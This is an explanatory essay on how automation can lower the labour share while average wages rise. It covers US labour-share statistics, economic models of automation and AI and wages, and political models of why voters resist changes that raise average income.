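# Automation, the Labour Share and Social Backlash When Average Wages Rise

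## What the labour share measures, and how pay can rise while it falls

Automation is the use of machines or software for tasks that people did before. It lets an economy produce more with the same number of workers, and some of the gain can reach those workers as higher pay. If the incomes of the people who own the machines, software and firms grow faster still, the labour share, which is the fraction of total income that goes to workers, falls even as pay rises. People have often resisted machines through strikes, sabotage, protest, votes and restrictive laws. The puzzle is why they might do so when average pay is rising, since workers would seem to have little reason to fight technology that has raised their pay.

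The arithmetic comes first. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, pictures the economy's income as one giant paycheck. The labour share is the percentage of it that goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits. The capital share is the rest, which goes to owners as profit, interest and rent. Dividing both total pay and total output by the number of workers gives

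$$\text{average wage} = \text{labour share} \times \text{output per worker}$$

This is an identity, so it holds by definition in any economy, however automated. It shows which two quantities to watch, but it can't be used to predict what automation will do to wages.

Suppose output per worker rises from 100 to 150 while the labour share falls from 60% to 50%. The average wage rises from 60 to 75, or 25%, and capital income per worker rises from 40 to 75, or 88%. Capital owners used to receive two-thirds as much as workers and now receive the same amount. Had output stayed at 100, the same fall in the share would have cut the wage to 50. With this fall in the share, the average wage rises only if output per worker grows by more than 20% (60 divided by 50 is 1.2).

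Recent American data roughly fit this pattern, though not in every quarter. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs site Indeed, reported that output per hour in private business outside farming was 2.9% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Real hourly compensation, which is pay and benefits after inflation, was 1.4% higher. Compensation therefore rose about half as fast as output per hour, and the labour share fell. In the second quarter, however, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that real hourly compensation was 0.1% lower than a year earlier.

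Prices explain some of that. The identity is exact only when pay and output are adjusted with the same prices, and workers buy a different basket of goods from the one businesses sell. In the second quarter of 2026, hourly compensation rose at an annual rate of 2.7% in dollars but fell at a rate of 3.1% after inflation, so consumer prices were rising at about 6% a year. A burst of inflation like that can reduce what wages buy even without automation.

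The labour share can also rise in bad times. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*, employees' share of American income rose from 49.5% in 1929 to 52.9% in 1932, because profits fell faster than payrolls during the Depression. It rose again in the recessions of 2008 and 2020.

### Who is behind the average

The average wage is total pay divided by workers or hours. The median wage is the pay of the worker in the middle, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose five workers earn 30, 45, 50, 70 and 105. Their average is 60 and their median is 50. After automation they earn 25, 40, 48, 92 and 170. The average is now 75, as in the example above, but the median has fallen to 48 and three of the five earn less than before. The labour share does not show this, because a chief executive's salary and bonus count as labour income in the same way as a cleaner's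 wages.

Average pay can also rise without anybody getting a raise. If software replaces the two lowest-paid of the original five workers and they find no other work, the average among those still employed rises from 60 to 75.

If the people who resist automation are the three whose pay fell, ordinary self-interest explains their resistance, even though average pay rose. It is harder to explain why a worker whose pay rose from 70 to 92 would still vote, strike or march against the change. Evidence that "automation causes backlash" is relevant to the second case only if it separates workers whose pay rose from those whose pay fell.

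The average also conceals differences in who owns capital. If every household owned an equal share of the country's capital, households would get back as profits what they lost in wages. In the United States, ownership is very unequal. The Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts showed the richest tenth of households holding about 87% of shares owned directly or through funds in 2024, and the poorer half about 1%. Those figures leave out shares inside workplace pension plans, which more people have. Counting retirement accounts, 58% of families owned some stock in the Fed's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, though only 21% held any directly. Homes are a more widely held form of capital, and about two-thirds of families owned one. Phillips suggests that strong returns to capital may help explain why working Americans have sought more exposure to the stock market since the pandemic,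 but most of them started from very little.

If every household in the example earns the same wage but the richest tenth receives 87% of capital income, a household in that tenth has about 6.2 times the income of a household outside it before the change and about 8.5 times afterwards. Incomes rise by 30% outside the top tenth and by 78% inside it, and the top tenth's part of all income goes from 41% to just under half. Actual capital income includes rents and the value of living in one's own home, which are more evenly spread than company shares, so the true effect would be milder but in the same direction.

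### Two American series, and why they disagree

News reports in 2026 gave two record lows for the American labour share, 52.8% and 49.6%. The figures come from different agencies, which measure different things.

The higher figure is for the second quarter of 2026 and comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The BLS series runs from 1947. Nordqvist (2026), in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, explains that it covers the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms, government, nonprofit institutions and the rental value of owner-occupied homes, and that it expresses pay as a percentage of the current-dollar value those businesses add. Headlines that call it a share of GDP or of national income are therefore imprecise. The share peaked at 66.2% at the end of 1960. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national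 income falls to record low* (2026) quotes the Federal Reserve official Michael Barr as saying that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. It was still 63.9% at the start of 2000, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026).

BLS revises these numbers. It lowered its first estimate for the first quarter of 2026 from 54.1% to 53.7%, and for the second quarter from 52.9% to 52.8%. The next revision could erase a record set by a tenth or two of a point, but it will not erase the fall of eleven points since 2000.

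The labour share probably fell to another low in the third quarter. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports, from the BLS release of 5 November, that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% and unit labour costs fell at a rate of 0.7%. Unit labour cost is the compensation a business pays per unit of output. Dividing it by the unit's price gives the labour share, so the share falls when unit labour costs fall and prices rise. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) implies that prices across the whole economy were rising at about 2% a year. If business prices did the same, the BLS share fell to roughly 52.4% or 52.5%. This estimate is inferred from unit labour costs and prices, and BLS's own figure may differ by a few tenths of a percentage point.

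The lower figure, 49.6%, is employees' pay and benefits as a percentage of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Gross domestic income is all the income earned from production in the country, including government and housing. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) attributes the figure to the Commerce Department. The annual series from the department's Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) peaked at 58.4% in 1970 and, after the September 2026 revision, stood at 50.9% for 2025.

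A rough check supports the reported number. Total employee compensation ran at $16.35 trillion a year in the second quarter, according to the *National Income* series in ALFRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's archive of official data. GDP, which should in principle equal gross domestic income, is about $33 trillion, which gives a ratio of 49.5%. Because the GDP figure is rounded, the check is too imprecise to distinguish 49.6% from 50.1%, but it does rule out a gross error. The same series shows total pay up 4.8% in a year before inflation, so pay was growing while its share fell. Corporate profits grew more, rising by $384 billion at an annual rate in the second quarter alone, compared with $186 billion for total pay.

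| | BLS labour share | BEA compensation share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covers | Private business outside farming | Whole economy |
| Self-employed people | Part of their income counts as pay, by estimate | Their income does not count as pay |
| Peak | 66.2% (late 1960) | 58.4% (1970) |
| In 2000 | 63.9% (first quarter) | 56.6% |
| Latest reported | 52.8% (second quarter 2026) | 49.6% (third quarter 2026) |

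Self-employment accounts for part of the gap between the columns. The income of a plumber who works alone is partly a wage and partly a return on a van and tools. BEA records all of it as business owners' income, outside employee compensation. BLS assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees and counts that amount as labour income. Housing lowers the BEA figure further because rent is almost entirely capital income. Government raises it because national accountants record no profit there.

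The BLS method has its own weakness. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin found that about a third of the fall in the headline measure over the preceding quarter-century came from increasingly underestimating the labour income of the self-employed. This error does not explain the other two-thirds, and the BEA series, which makes no such estimate, has also fallen by seven points since 2000.

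The BEA series is a poor guide over very long periods. Workers will probably receive under half of all income in 2026, for the first time since 1929, as Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports. International Business Times calls 2026 the first such year since records began in 1929, but BEA's table puts the share in 1929 at 49.5%. The two years are hardly comparable, because farmers and shopkeepers were a far larger part of the workforce in 1929 and the table counts none of their labour as employee pay. Employees' share of income today is about as low as it was then, even though a much larger proportion of workers are now employees.

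### Other rich countries

Whether the decline is worldwide depends on the same accounting choices. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman studied the corporate sector in dozens of countries and found that the labour share had fallen in most of them since the early 1980s, by about five percentage points overall. Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton, in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-housing) Labor Share* (2020), objected that the corporate sector, as measured outside the United States, often includes housing and some self-employed people. When they made the data comparable across countries, the American fall remained, but the major European economies showed no similar fall. Robots and computers spread through all of these countries, so it is hard to explain by technology alone why the labour share fell in only some of them, though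 technology could still be the main cause of the American fall.

### Rival explanations

Economists do not agree on why the American share fell. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) describes them as divided over how much to put down to weaker bargaining power, to automation and to changes in how businesses record their income. Sunil (2026), in *US workers’ share of GDP falls to record low*, adds globalisation. The research literature has at least these candidates:

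- **Technology.** Machines take over tasks, or become so cheap that firms use them in place of people. Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed about half of the global decline to cheaper investment goods. Their account needs a high elasticity of substitution, meaning that producers replace labour with capital readily when relative prices change. Elsby and his co-authors found only limited support for it in American data.
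- **Trade.** Firms move the labour-intensive stages of production abroad, and what stays at home uses more capital per worker. Elsby and his co-authors thought this the leading candidate for the United States.
- **Market concentration.** Sales shift towards a few very large firms that pay out a small part of their revenue in wages, or firms with little competition raise prices above costs.
- **Weaker unions.** Workers lose rents, the part of their pay above what would keep them in the job, and shareholders collect them. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers make this case in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* (2020).
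- **Demography.** When the labour force grows slowly, fewer new firms start up. The average firm becomes older and larger, and such firms tend to have lower labour shares.
- **Bookkeeping.** Owner-managers have tax reasons to take their earnings as business profit instead of salary, which lowers the measured share even if nobody's income has changed.

These explanations overlap. A large firm may owe its position to better software, and a threat to automate or to move a plant abroad weakens a union in negotiations.

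How a fall in the labour share affects pay depends on its cause, because the cause also affects output per worker, the second term of the identity. Between 2000 and mid-2026 the BLS share fell from 63.9% to 52.8%. If output per worker would have been the same at the old share, pay today would be about a fifth higher (63.9 divided by 52.8 is 1.21). If the share fell only because owners gained bargaining power, output per worker might well have been the same, and workers have lost the full amount. If firms used market power to raise prices and hold back production, output per worker may also have fallen, lowering wages further. If automation lowered the share, it presumably did so by making production cheaper, and without it there would have been less output to divide. David Autor and B. N. Kausik go further and argue that automation can raise the average wage by lowering the labour share.

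The return on capital offers a clue about the latest drop in the labour share. Phillips quotes the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who finds that the rate of return in nonfinancial companies has been unusually high through early 2026, with a step up between the years before the pandemic and the years after it. If firms had only added more machines of the same kind, the return on each dollar of capital should have fallen. A higher return fits better with stronger pricing power, weaker bargaining power for workers, or technology that makes capital more useful, but it doesn't show which of these is responsible. A sudden step around 2020 looks odd for automation, which usually spreads gradually. Whether AI has added to the labour share's fall since then is still disputed.

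## Economic models in which automation raises average wages

Economists use models to work out whether automation adds enough output to raise the average wage even though the labour share falls. The most optimistic estimate is from *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), by David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, and B. N. Kausik, an independent researcher. They estimate that further automation in the United States and eleven other rich countries would raise the average wage while lowering the labour share. Other models show a smaller gain, no gain or a loss. Most of the disagreement is about how much machines lower production costs and who collects the saving.

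### The labour share that maximises the wage

Let λ be the labour share, w the average wage per hour and k the capital-labour ratio. Autor and Kausik assume constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the capital and twice the labour produce twice the output. Output per hour then depends only on k and on the technology in use. They label each technology by the labour share that goes with it, so a more automated technology has a lower λ. This gives

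$$w = \lambda \, Y(k, 1, \lambda)$$

where Y(k, 1, λ) is what one hour of labour produces with k units of capital. The labour share now appears twice, once as the workers' slice and once as a description of the technology. Taking logarithms and differentiating separates the two roles:

$$\frac{d \ln w}{d \ln \lambda} = 1 + \lambda \, \frac{\partial \ln Y}{\partial \lambda}$$

The left-hand side is the percentage change in the wage when the labour share rises by 1%. The 1 on the right is the direct effect: with output unchanged, a 1% larger slice means 1% higher pay. The other term is the indirect effect, which is negative if less automated technologies produce less. The wage peaks where the two cancel, at

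$$\lambda^* = -\frac{1}{\partial \ln Y / \partial \lambda}$$

provided the wage curve bends downwards there. Apart from λ itself, only k enters this condition, so the wage-maximising share and the maximum wage both depend only on the capital-labour ratio. If the actual share is above λ*, automating a little more adds enough output to make up for the smaller slice.

The simplest example uses the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which output per hour is $Ak^{1-\lambda}$. A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of productivity that the amounts of capital and labour do not account for. The wage is then

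$$w = \lambda A k^{1-\lambda}$$

With A = 1, k = 100 and a labour share of 0.6, output per hour is 6.31 and the wage is 3.79. With a share of 0.5, output is 10 and the wage is 5.00. The workers' share has fallen by a sixth, but output has risen by 58%, so the wage is up 32%. The wage peaks at 8.0, when the labour share is λ* = 1/ln k, or about 0.22.

For their estimates, Autor and Kausik use a more general function that lets the elasticity of substitution, σ, differ from one. They fit it to American data for 1954 to 2019 and to data from about 1995 to 2021 for Japan, the United Kingdom and nine EU countries. For the United States they find that a 1% fall in the labour share (from 0.600 to 0.594, say) raises the average wage by 2.40%. The effect is positive in all twelve countries, smallest in Italy and largest in Denmark.

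The American labour share fell by about 0.1% a year over the period, and Autor and Kausik attribute 15.7% of real wage growth to that fall. They attribute most of the rest to TFP growth and more capital per hour. In the other eleven countries the labour share rose by an average of 0.06% a year, which they estimate reduced wage growth by an amount equal to 6.1% of the growth that took place.

### Changing the units reverses the result

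If k = 100 in the example means $100 of capital per hour of work, measuring the same machines in hundreds of dollars makes k = 1 without changing anything in the economy. But one raised to any power is one, so if A is still 1, output per hour is 1 at either labour share, and cutting the share from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers the wage from 0.60 to 0.50.

The two calculations disagree because A can't be 1 in both. To describe the original economy in the new units, A has to be 6.31 when the labour share is 0.6 and 10 when it is 0.5, so holding A fixed in dollars is a different assumption from holding it fixed in hundreds of dollars. In a Cobb-Douglas economy with exactly one unit of capital per hour, output equals A whatever the labour share. Fixing A therefore means assuming that automation doesn't change output at that level of capital, and raises it by more the further k rises above it. The choice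 of unit thus determines how productive machines are assumed to be. With dollars as the unit, the assumption gives 58% more output from the same machines and workers.

Economists who work with this family of functions have known about the problem for decades. Olivier de La Grandville proposed a remedy in 1989 and developed it with Rainer Klump, and Klump, Peter McAdam and Alpo Willman survey the later work in *The Normalized CES Production Function* (2012). They pick a baseline at which capital per hour is k₀ and output per hour is y₀, and measure everything relative to it. The Cobb-Douglas function becomes

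$$y = y_0 \left(\frac{k}{k_0}\right)^{1-\lambda}$$

and the units cancel. At the baseline the wage is just λy₀, so a lower labour share means a proportionally lower wage unless automation also raises y₀. Normalisation doesn't show that the rise in y₀ is small. It shows that the researcher has to get it from evidence, because the formula can't supply it. With capital unchanged, y₀ would have to clear the 20% threshold worked out earlier before a fall in the share from 0.6 to 0.5 could raise the wage.

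The same difficulty affects the estimate of 2.40. With σ close to one, a 1% rise in the labour share changes the wage by roughly 1 − λ ln k percent. With a labour share a little over 0.6, this equals −2.40 when k is around 200, or about $200 of capital per hour worked. If capital is measured in thousands of dollars, k is 0.2, and the same formula implies that a 1% fall in the share lowers the wage by about 2%. Refitting the equation in the new units would change its other coefficient too, but a sound estimate shouldn't depend on the units used. Autor and Kausik convert the Japanese data into euros for comparability with the rest. If they had left capital in yen, ln k for Japan would have been 4.9 higher.

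The regressions also do not test the main assumption, because Autor and Kausik fix the coefficient on (1 − λ) ln k, the term that produces nearly all of the 2.40, at one. They subtract this term from output per hour (adjusted for TFP) and estimate how much of the remainder a curvature term explains. It explains 23% of the variation for the United States and 15% for the other countries, though a low R² is not a serious problem in itself because the curvature term is small. The reported standard error of 0.04 includes uncertainty about the curvature but not about whether automation raises output by nearly as much as the fixed coefficient implies. For the eleven other countries, the curvature coefficient is 0.39 with a standard error of 0.30, so it could easily be zero.

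In ordinary growth accounting, a falling labour share lowers wage growth. Growth in output per hour is divided into TFP growth and the contribution of extra capital, with TFP growth including any output that automation adds at a given level of capital. Wage growth is the sum of those two contributions plus the percentage change in the labour share, so a share that falls by 0.1% a year lowers annual wage growth by 0.1 points. In Autor and Kausik's calculation, the falling share instead adds about 0.24 points, because they treat A as independent of λ and credit the automation gain to the falling share separately.

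They do, however, expect wages to fall directly, with no gain in output to compensate, if the labour share fell because firms gained market power or extracted rents. As the previous section showed, economists attribute part of the American decline to those causes. The theorem that there can be a labour share above which automation raises average wages is sound, but it is hard to tell from these estimates whether any country is above it.

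### What a machine saves

Another group of models starts with the cost of doing particular tasks. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a long list of tasks, each done by workers or machines. When machines take over a task, the displacement effect lowers demand for the workers who used to do it. The productivity effect raises demand for labour in the remaining tasks, because production has become cheaper and output expands. In this model automation always lowers the labour share, and it may lower total demand for labour too. Even where the productivity effect is strong, output per worker rises by more than wages, as Acemoglu and Restrepo point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*.

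When an economy creates new tasks for people, such as writing software or running clinical trials, labour regains some of the work it lost to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, and in their model it always raises both the labour share and the demand for labour. They attribute the slower growth of American employment over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

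A mediocre machine can displace as many workers as an excellent one, but it raises productivity less. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore argue that the technologies most dangerous to wages are the "so-so" ones, which are just good enough for firms to adopt but save very little. Self-checkout tills are a common example, because a shop may need fewer cashiers without groceries becoming noticeably cheaper.

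Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, give a formula for the saving. Automating a task raises TFP by the task's weight in the economy multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of its cost with labour to its cost with machines. This ratio is the same whether capital is measured in dollars or thousands of dollars. Their production function is also Cobb-Douglas, but its A changes as automation proceeds.

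The formula shows how much cheaper than labour a machine must be for automation to raise the average wage. Suppose automation lowers the labour share from 0.60 to 0.59 and capital per worker stays the same. The smaller share alone lowers the wage by about 1.7%. If the machines save around 30% of the cost of the tasks they take over, the figure Moll and colleagues and Acemoglu and Restrepo both use, output rises by roughly 0.3% and the wage falls by about 1.4%. For the wage not to fall, labour would have to cost more than five times as much as the machines for those tasks. Autor and Kausik's American estimate also holds capital per worker constant, and by this formula it would require machines to do newly automated tasks for less than 1% of what labour costs. Some software may be that cheap, but industrial robots, the source of the 30% figure, cost far more relative to labour.

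### Who supplies the machines

Capital per worker doesn't stay the same for long. Automation makes capital more profitable, people invest, and the extra machines make the remaining workers more productive. How much of the gain reaches workers depends on how far investment goes. Moll and colleagues use an accounting relation that holds in any competitive economy with constant returns:

$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} = \lambda \, \Delta \ln w + (1-\lambda)\, \Delta \ln R$$

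The rental cost of capital, R, is the return its owners receive plus depreciation. Any productivity gain must go to workers as higher wages or to owners as a higher return.

In textbook models, savers supply any amount of capital at a fixed long-run return. Investment continues until R is back at its original level, and the entire gain goes to wages. In the example above, a 0.3% gain in TFP then raises the average wage by 0.5%. So-so automation also raises the average wage in these models, though the gain may be tiny and the workers whose tasks are automated may still lose.

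Moll and colleagues drop the assumption that savers will supply unlimited capital at a fixed return. In their model, families sometimes lose or spend their whole fortune, because a business fails, an heir squanders the money or someone dies without caring what they leave behind. Those families then have to start saving again from their wages. Because of these losses, savers build up a larger stock of capital only if the return is permanently higher. If families lose their fortunes often enough, so much of the gain from automation goes to savers through this higher return that the average wage falls permanently.

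They illustrate this with an American-style economy in which automation raises capital's share of income from 34.5% to 43% between 1980 and 2014 and raises TFP by 2.5%. Output rises by 11%, but the mean wage is 3% lower in 2020 than it would have been without automation, and 1% lower in the long run. Under the accounting relation, if the rental cost of capital rises by a tenth, from 11.5% to about 12.6%, owners collect 0.345 × 10%, or 3.45%, which is more than the entire 2.5% TFP gain, so the mean wage falls. This happens even though capital in the example is fairly responsive, growing by about half for each extra percentage point of return.

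A higher return on capital also widens the wealth gap, because the wealth of people who already own capital grows faster. In the full version of the model, wages fall at the bottom and middle while capital income becomes concentrated at the top. The automation of routine jobs accounts for about three-quarters of the measured increase in inequality among the very highest American incomes.

Economists can check the theory against data on the return to wealth. Interest rates on government bonds have fallen since 1980, which appears to count against it, but Moll and colleagues argue that the relevant measure is the return on everything investors own, including businesses and shares. They estimate that this return rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points. The rise fits their theory, though weaker unions or greater market power could also have caused it.

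### Automation that removes well-paid jobs

In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) also arrive at a disappointing figure for wages, but for a different reason. Capital is available at a constant price in their model, so if labour markets were competitive, automation would always raise the average wage. But some jobs pay rents because of union contracts, licensing rules or employers paying extra to keep staff motivated. Firms compare the cost of a machine with the wage they pay, including the rent, so they have the strongest reason to automate the best-paid jobs.

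A firm can profit from automation that makes the economy poorer. Suppose a worker earns $27 an hour and could earn and produce $20 in another job. If her employer replaces her with a machine that does her work for $24, it saves $3 an hour, and she loses $7 by moving to the other job. Together they are $4 worse off, because the machine costs $24 an hour, while keeping her in the job would have meant giving up only $20 of output elsewhere. Acemoglu makes the same point in *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages* (Dizikes, 2026): "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity."

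For a particular group of workers g, such as middle-aged men without a college degree, the simplest version of the model gives the change in average pay as

$$\Delta \ln \bar{w}_g = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Delta \ln y - \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\delta_g - \rho\,\delta_g$$

Here y is total output and δ is the share of the group's work that machines take over. ε measures how easily one task can replace another. Acemoglu and Restrepo use a value of 0.5 from earlier research. ρ is the proportion by which rents in the automated jobs exceeded the group's average. The three terms are the productivity effect, the displacement effect and the loss of rents.

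Acemoglu and Restrepo apply a fuller version to 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016. They estimate that automation raised output by 14.4%, which by itself would have raised every group's pay by 28.8%. In the simple formula, with ρ at their estimate of 0.35, pay would rise by about 17% for a group that lost 5% of its work and fall by about 18% for a group that lost 20%. Actual losses are more spread out because displaced workers compete for other people's jobs and lower pay there. Exposed groups end up with around 40% of the damage from displacement, but they bear the whole loss of rents.

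| Estimated effect of US automation, 1980–2016 | Ignoring lost rents | Including lost rents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average real wage | +4.5% | +0.5% |
| Men without a college degree | −2.4% | −8.0% |
| Women without a college degree | +2.4% | −2.2% |
| Total factor productivity | +3.0% | +0.3% |

A gain of half a percent over 36 years is very small. Output grew far more than wages or productivity because most of the extra output went into making the machines; consumption rose by less than half a percent. American TFP rose by about 30% over the same period, so nearly all TFP growth came from other technologies. If this is right, we can learn little about how automation affected average wages from the fact that they rose while it spread. Acemoglu and Restrepo also attribute 52% of the growth in wage inequality between groups to automation, including 10 percentage points from lost rents.

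Two findings suggest that workers lost rents. Within the groups most exposed to automation, pay fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where jobs with rents should be, and less at the very bottom and top. Workers in these groups also moved out of industries and occupations that pay unusually well, where people who lose their jobs take large pay cuts and where few people quit. Low quit rates help identify rents because people should not be especially reluctant to leave a job that pays well only to make up for danger or boredom.

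The exact figures are much less certain than the pattern. Acemoglu and Restrepo didn't have data on savings for most technologies, so they assumed that the 30% figure for industrial robots applied to all of them. They also treated rents as fixed, although a union might accept lower pay to keep a plant open. With ρ at 0.20, lost rents cancel about 60% of the productivity gain. At 0.50, automation lowers the average wage by 0.7% and also reduces TFP.

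Opposing automation needn't mean opposing a change that makes the country richer. In the $27 example, a worker who blocked the machine would protect her own pay and keep total output higher than if the machine were adopted. The workers who lose most in the model had good jobs for people with their education, in some cases because of collective bargaining, so they had a reason to resist and perhaps a union to help them.

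### When average wages rise, stagnate or fall

The work on returns and the work on rents concern different ways in which a productivity gain can fail to reach workers. The accounting relation can hold both:

$$\lambda \, \Delta \ln w = S - D - (1-\lambda)\,\Delta \ln R$$

S is the cost saving from automation, and D is the output lost when workers move from high-rent jobs to less productive ones. Average wages rise if S exceeds the sum of D and the extra return to capital, stagnate if S roughly equals that sum, and fall if S is smaller. If firms with market power keep part of the saving as profit instead of lowering prices, that part is also subtracted from S.

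In Acemoglu and Restrepo's main estimate, S is 3% and D is 2.7%, with no change in R. Neither they nor Moll and colleagues combine the two mechanisms, but the gain in average wages is so small that a 1% rise in the rental cost of capital would turn it into a small loss. New tasks, which the equation leaves out, could restore the gain.

### Models of AI, wages and wealth

Recent models apply these ideas to AI and differ mainly in whose work AI replaces. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into three groups. AI can replace the first group, which includes customer service staff and routine coders. The second, which includes machine-learning engineers, helps to build AI. The third, which includes nurses and managers, uses AI but neither competes with it nor builds it.

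In one model with three groups of workers, a firm can buy AI or hire a replaceable worker to do the same work, so the worker's wage must equal the price of AI. That price depends on the wages of the people who build AI. As AI becomes more productive, its price falls, and replaceable workers' pay falls with it in absolute terms. Builders' pay rises faster than GDP, and the third group's pay rises in line with GDP. The ratio of builders' pay to replaceable workers' pay depends only on AI's productivity, not on the number of people in each group. If builders account for half the cost of making AI, doubling its productivity quadruples the ratio.

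When AI companies compete, the model has no profits and no owners of capital. All income is wages, so the labour share stays at 100% and the average wage rises with output. Replaceable workers are still worse off than before AI arrived, so automation can give some workers a reason to resist even when the labour share does not fall. If a single company controls AI, it charges more and sells less. Replaceable workers then lose less, but output is also lower, and the company keeps part of it as profit.

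*AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an IMF working paper, adapts the model of Moll and colleagues to Britain, where about 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income are in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. In the model, AI therefore displaces more of the work of high earners, and wage inequality falls by 1.73 points on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 100. Wealth inequality rises by 7.18 points because high earners also own most of the assets whose returns go up. Routine automation, in the same model, raises wage inequality by 2.05 points and wealth inequality by 6.89 points.

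The fall in wage inequality is a fragile result. If AI makes lawyers and managers more productive as well as taking over some of their tasks, these workers lose less, low-paid workers gain less or even lose, and wage inequality may not fall. Rockall and colleagues also use a measure of exposure from 2021, which predates today's AI systems, and they set the overall size of the AI shock equal to that of past automation. The rise in wealth inequality is more robust across versions of their model. When firms can choose how much AI to adopt, they adopt more because replacing expensive workers saves more money, and wealth becomes even more unequal.

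The effect on wages may also change direction as AI improves. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) models workers who can do a task themselves or hand it to a machine. The effect on inequality depends on how good the machine is relative to the workers and on whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at others. In many of the paper's cases, inequality first falls and then rises as the technology improves. An early experiment in which AI helps the weakest workers most may therefore be a poor guide to what a stronger system will do.

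In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, Yango (2026) models AI as a separate kind of capital that replaces labour in some tasks and makes it more productive overall. Better AI raises average wages in this model unless firms can substitute AI for labour very easily. Yango puts the threshold well above standard estimates of the elasticity of substitution, but this is reassuring only if those estimates apply to AI, which can do a far wider range of tasks than earlier machinery.

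If AI automates nearly everything, the speed of automation matters as much as its extent. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models wages as the outcome of a race between automation, which removes tasks from workers, and investment, which makes their remaining tasks more valuable. Suppose investment can sustain growth of 5% a year and σ is 0.5. If automation proceeds at less than 2.5% a year, speeding it up makes wages grow faster, because it lets the economy use its abundant capital. Between 2.5% and 5%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. They grow by 4% a year when automation proceeds at 3%, and by 2% when it proceeds at 4%. Above 5%, wages settle at a constant level while output continues to rise, and the labour share falls towards zero.

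In the middle range, the labour share approaches 100% even though automation never stops, because the few tasks left to people become the bottleneck for everything else. This result holds only if some tasks always remain for people. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) notes that in all the standard models, including those of Acemoglu and Restrepo and of Moll and colleagues, sufficiently advanced automation sends the labour share towards zero. Wages could still be high in such an economy, but only if output grew enormously. If the labour share fell from 50% to 5%, output per worker would have to rise tenfold to keep the average wage unchanged.

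## Political models of who opposes a change that raises average income

Most voters may have good reasons to reject a new technology even when it raises average income. Economists and political scientists have built models in which a majority opposes such a change, although people care only about their own income and calculate it correctly. In some of these models, people don't know whether they will be among the winners. In others, they expect to own too little capital to benefit, or to lose the power that would let them claim part of the gains.

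### Not knowing who will gain

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, asked why governments so often fail to adopt policies that economists consider efficient. They had trade reform in mind, but their argument applies to any change whose winners and losers people cannot fully identify beforehand, including automation.

Suppose 100 people vote on whether to allow a new technology. Forty of them have safe jobs and are sure to gain 1 each. The other 60 hold exposed jobs, which consist largely of tasks that the technology can perform. Of these 60, 20 will gain 1 and 40 will lose 1, but nobody knows which. The total gain is 40 + 20 − 40 = 20, or 0.2 per person, and 60 of the 100 people end up better off. An exposed voter, however, has a one-in-three chance of gaining and a two-in-three chance of losing, and so expects

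$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$$

All 60 exposed voters vote no, and the technology loses by 60 votes to 40. If everyone had known in advance whether they would gain or lose, the 20 exposed winners would have voted yes and it would have passed by 60 to 40. The example assumes that nobody is averse to risk. Risk aversion would make the exposed voters even more opposed.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to accept a change that most of them will regret. Suppose 10 people are sure to gain 0.3 each. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067, but none of them knows which group they will be in. Each of the 90 expects to gain about 0.015, so everybody votes yes and 70 people end up worse off. Fernandez and Rodrik point out that voters can correct this mistake, because they find out how they fared and can repeal the change. Voters who reject a beneficial change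 do not find out how they would have fared, so they keep rejecting it. Fernandez and Rodrik therefore expect a bias towards the status quo.

The bias may be weaker with automation because firms usually install machines without a vote, so people find out how the change affects them whether or not they would have agreed to it. In the first example, 60 people should oppose the technology when it is new but only 40 once its effects are known, so the backlash should fade, whereas in the second example it should come late.

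As evidence, Fernandez and Rodrik cite Taiwan and South Korea in the 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments there opened the economy to trade against the wishes of business, and business later became the policy's strongest defender. This fits the model, but the firms that defended open trade may not have been the ones that had opposed it, because some opponents will have gone bankrupt and exporters will have grown.

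Ciccone showed in a 2004 comment, also titled *Resistance to Reform*, that the bias doesn't follow even in the original model. Workers who can stay in their old industry if moving proves too costly face limited losses, so uncertainty can make a reform more attractive to them. Once they have paid to move, they want to keep the reform, even if they would have voted against it had they known the cost in advance.

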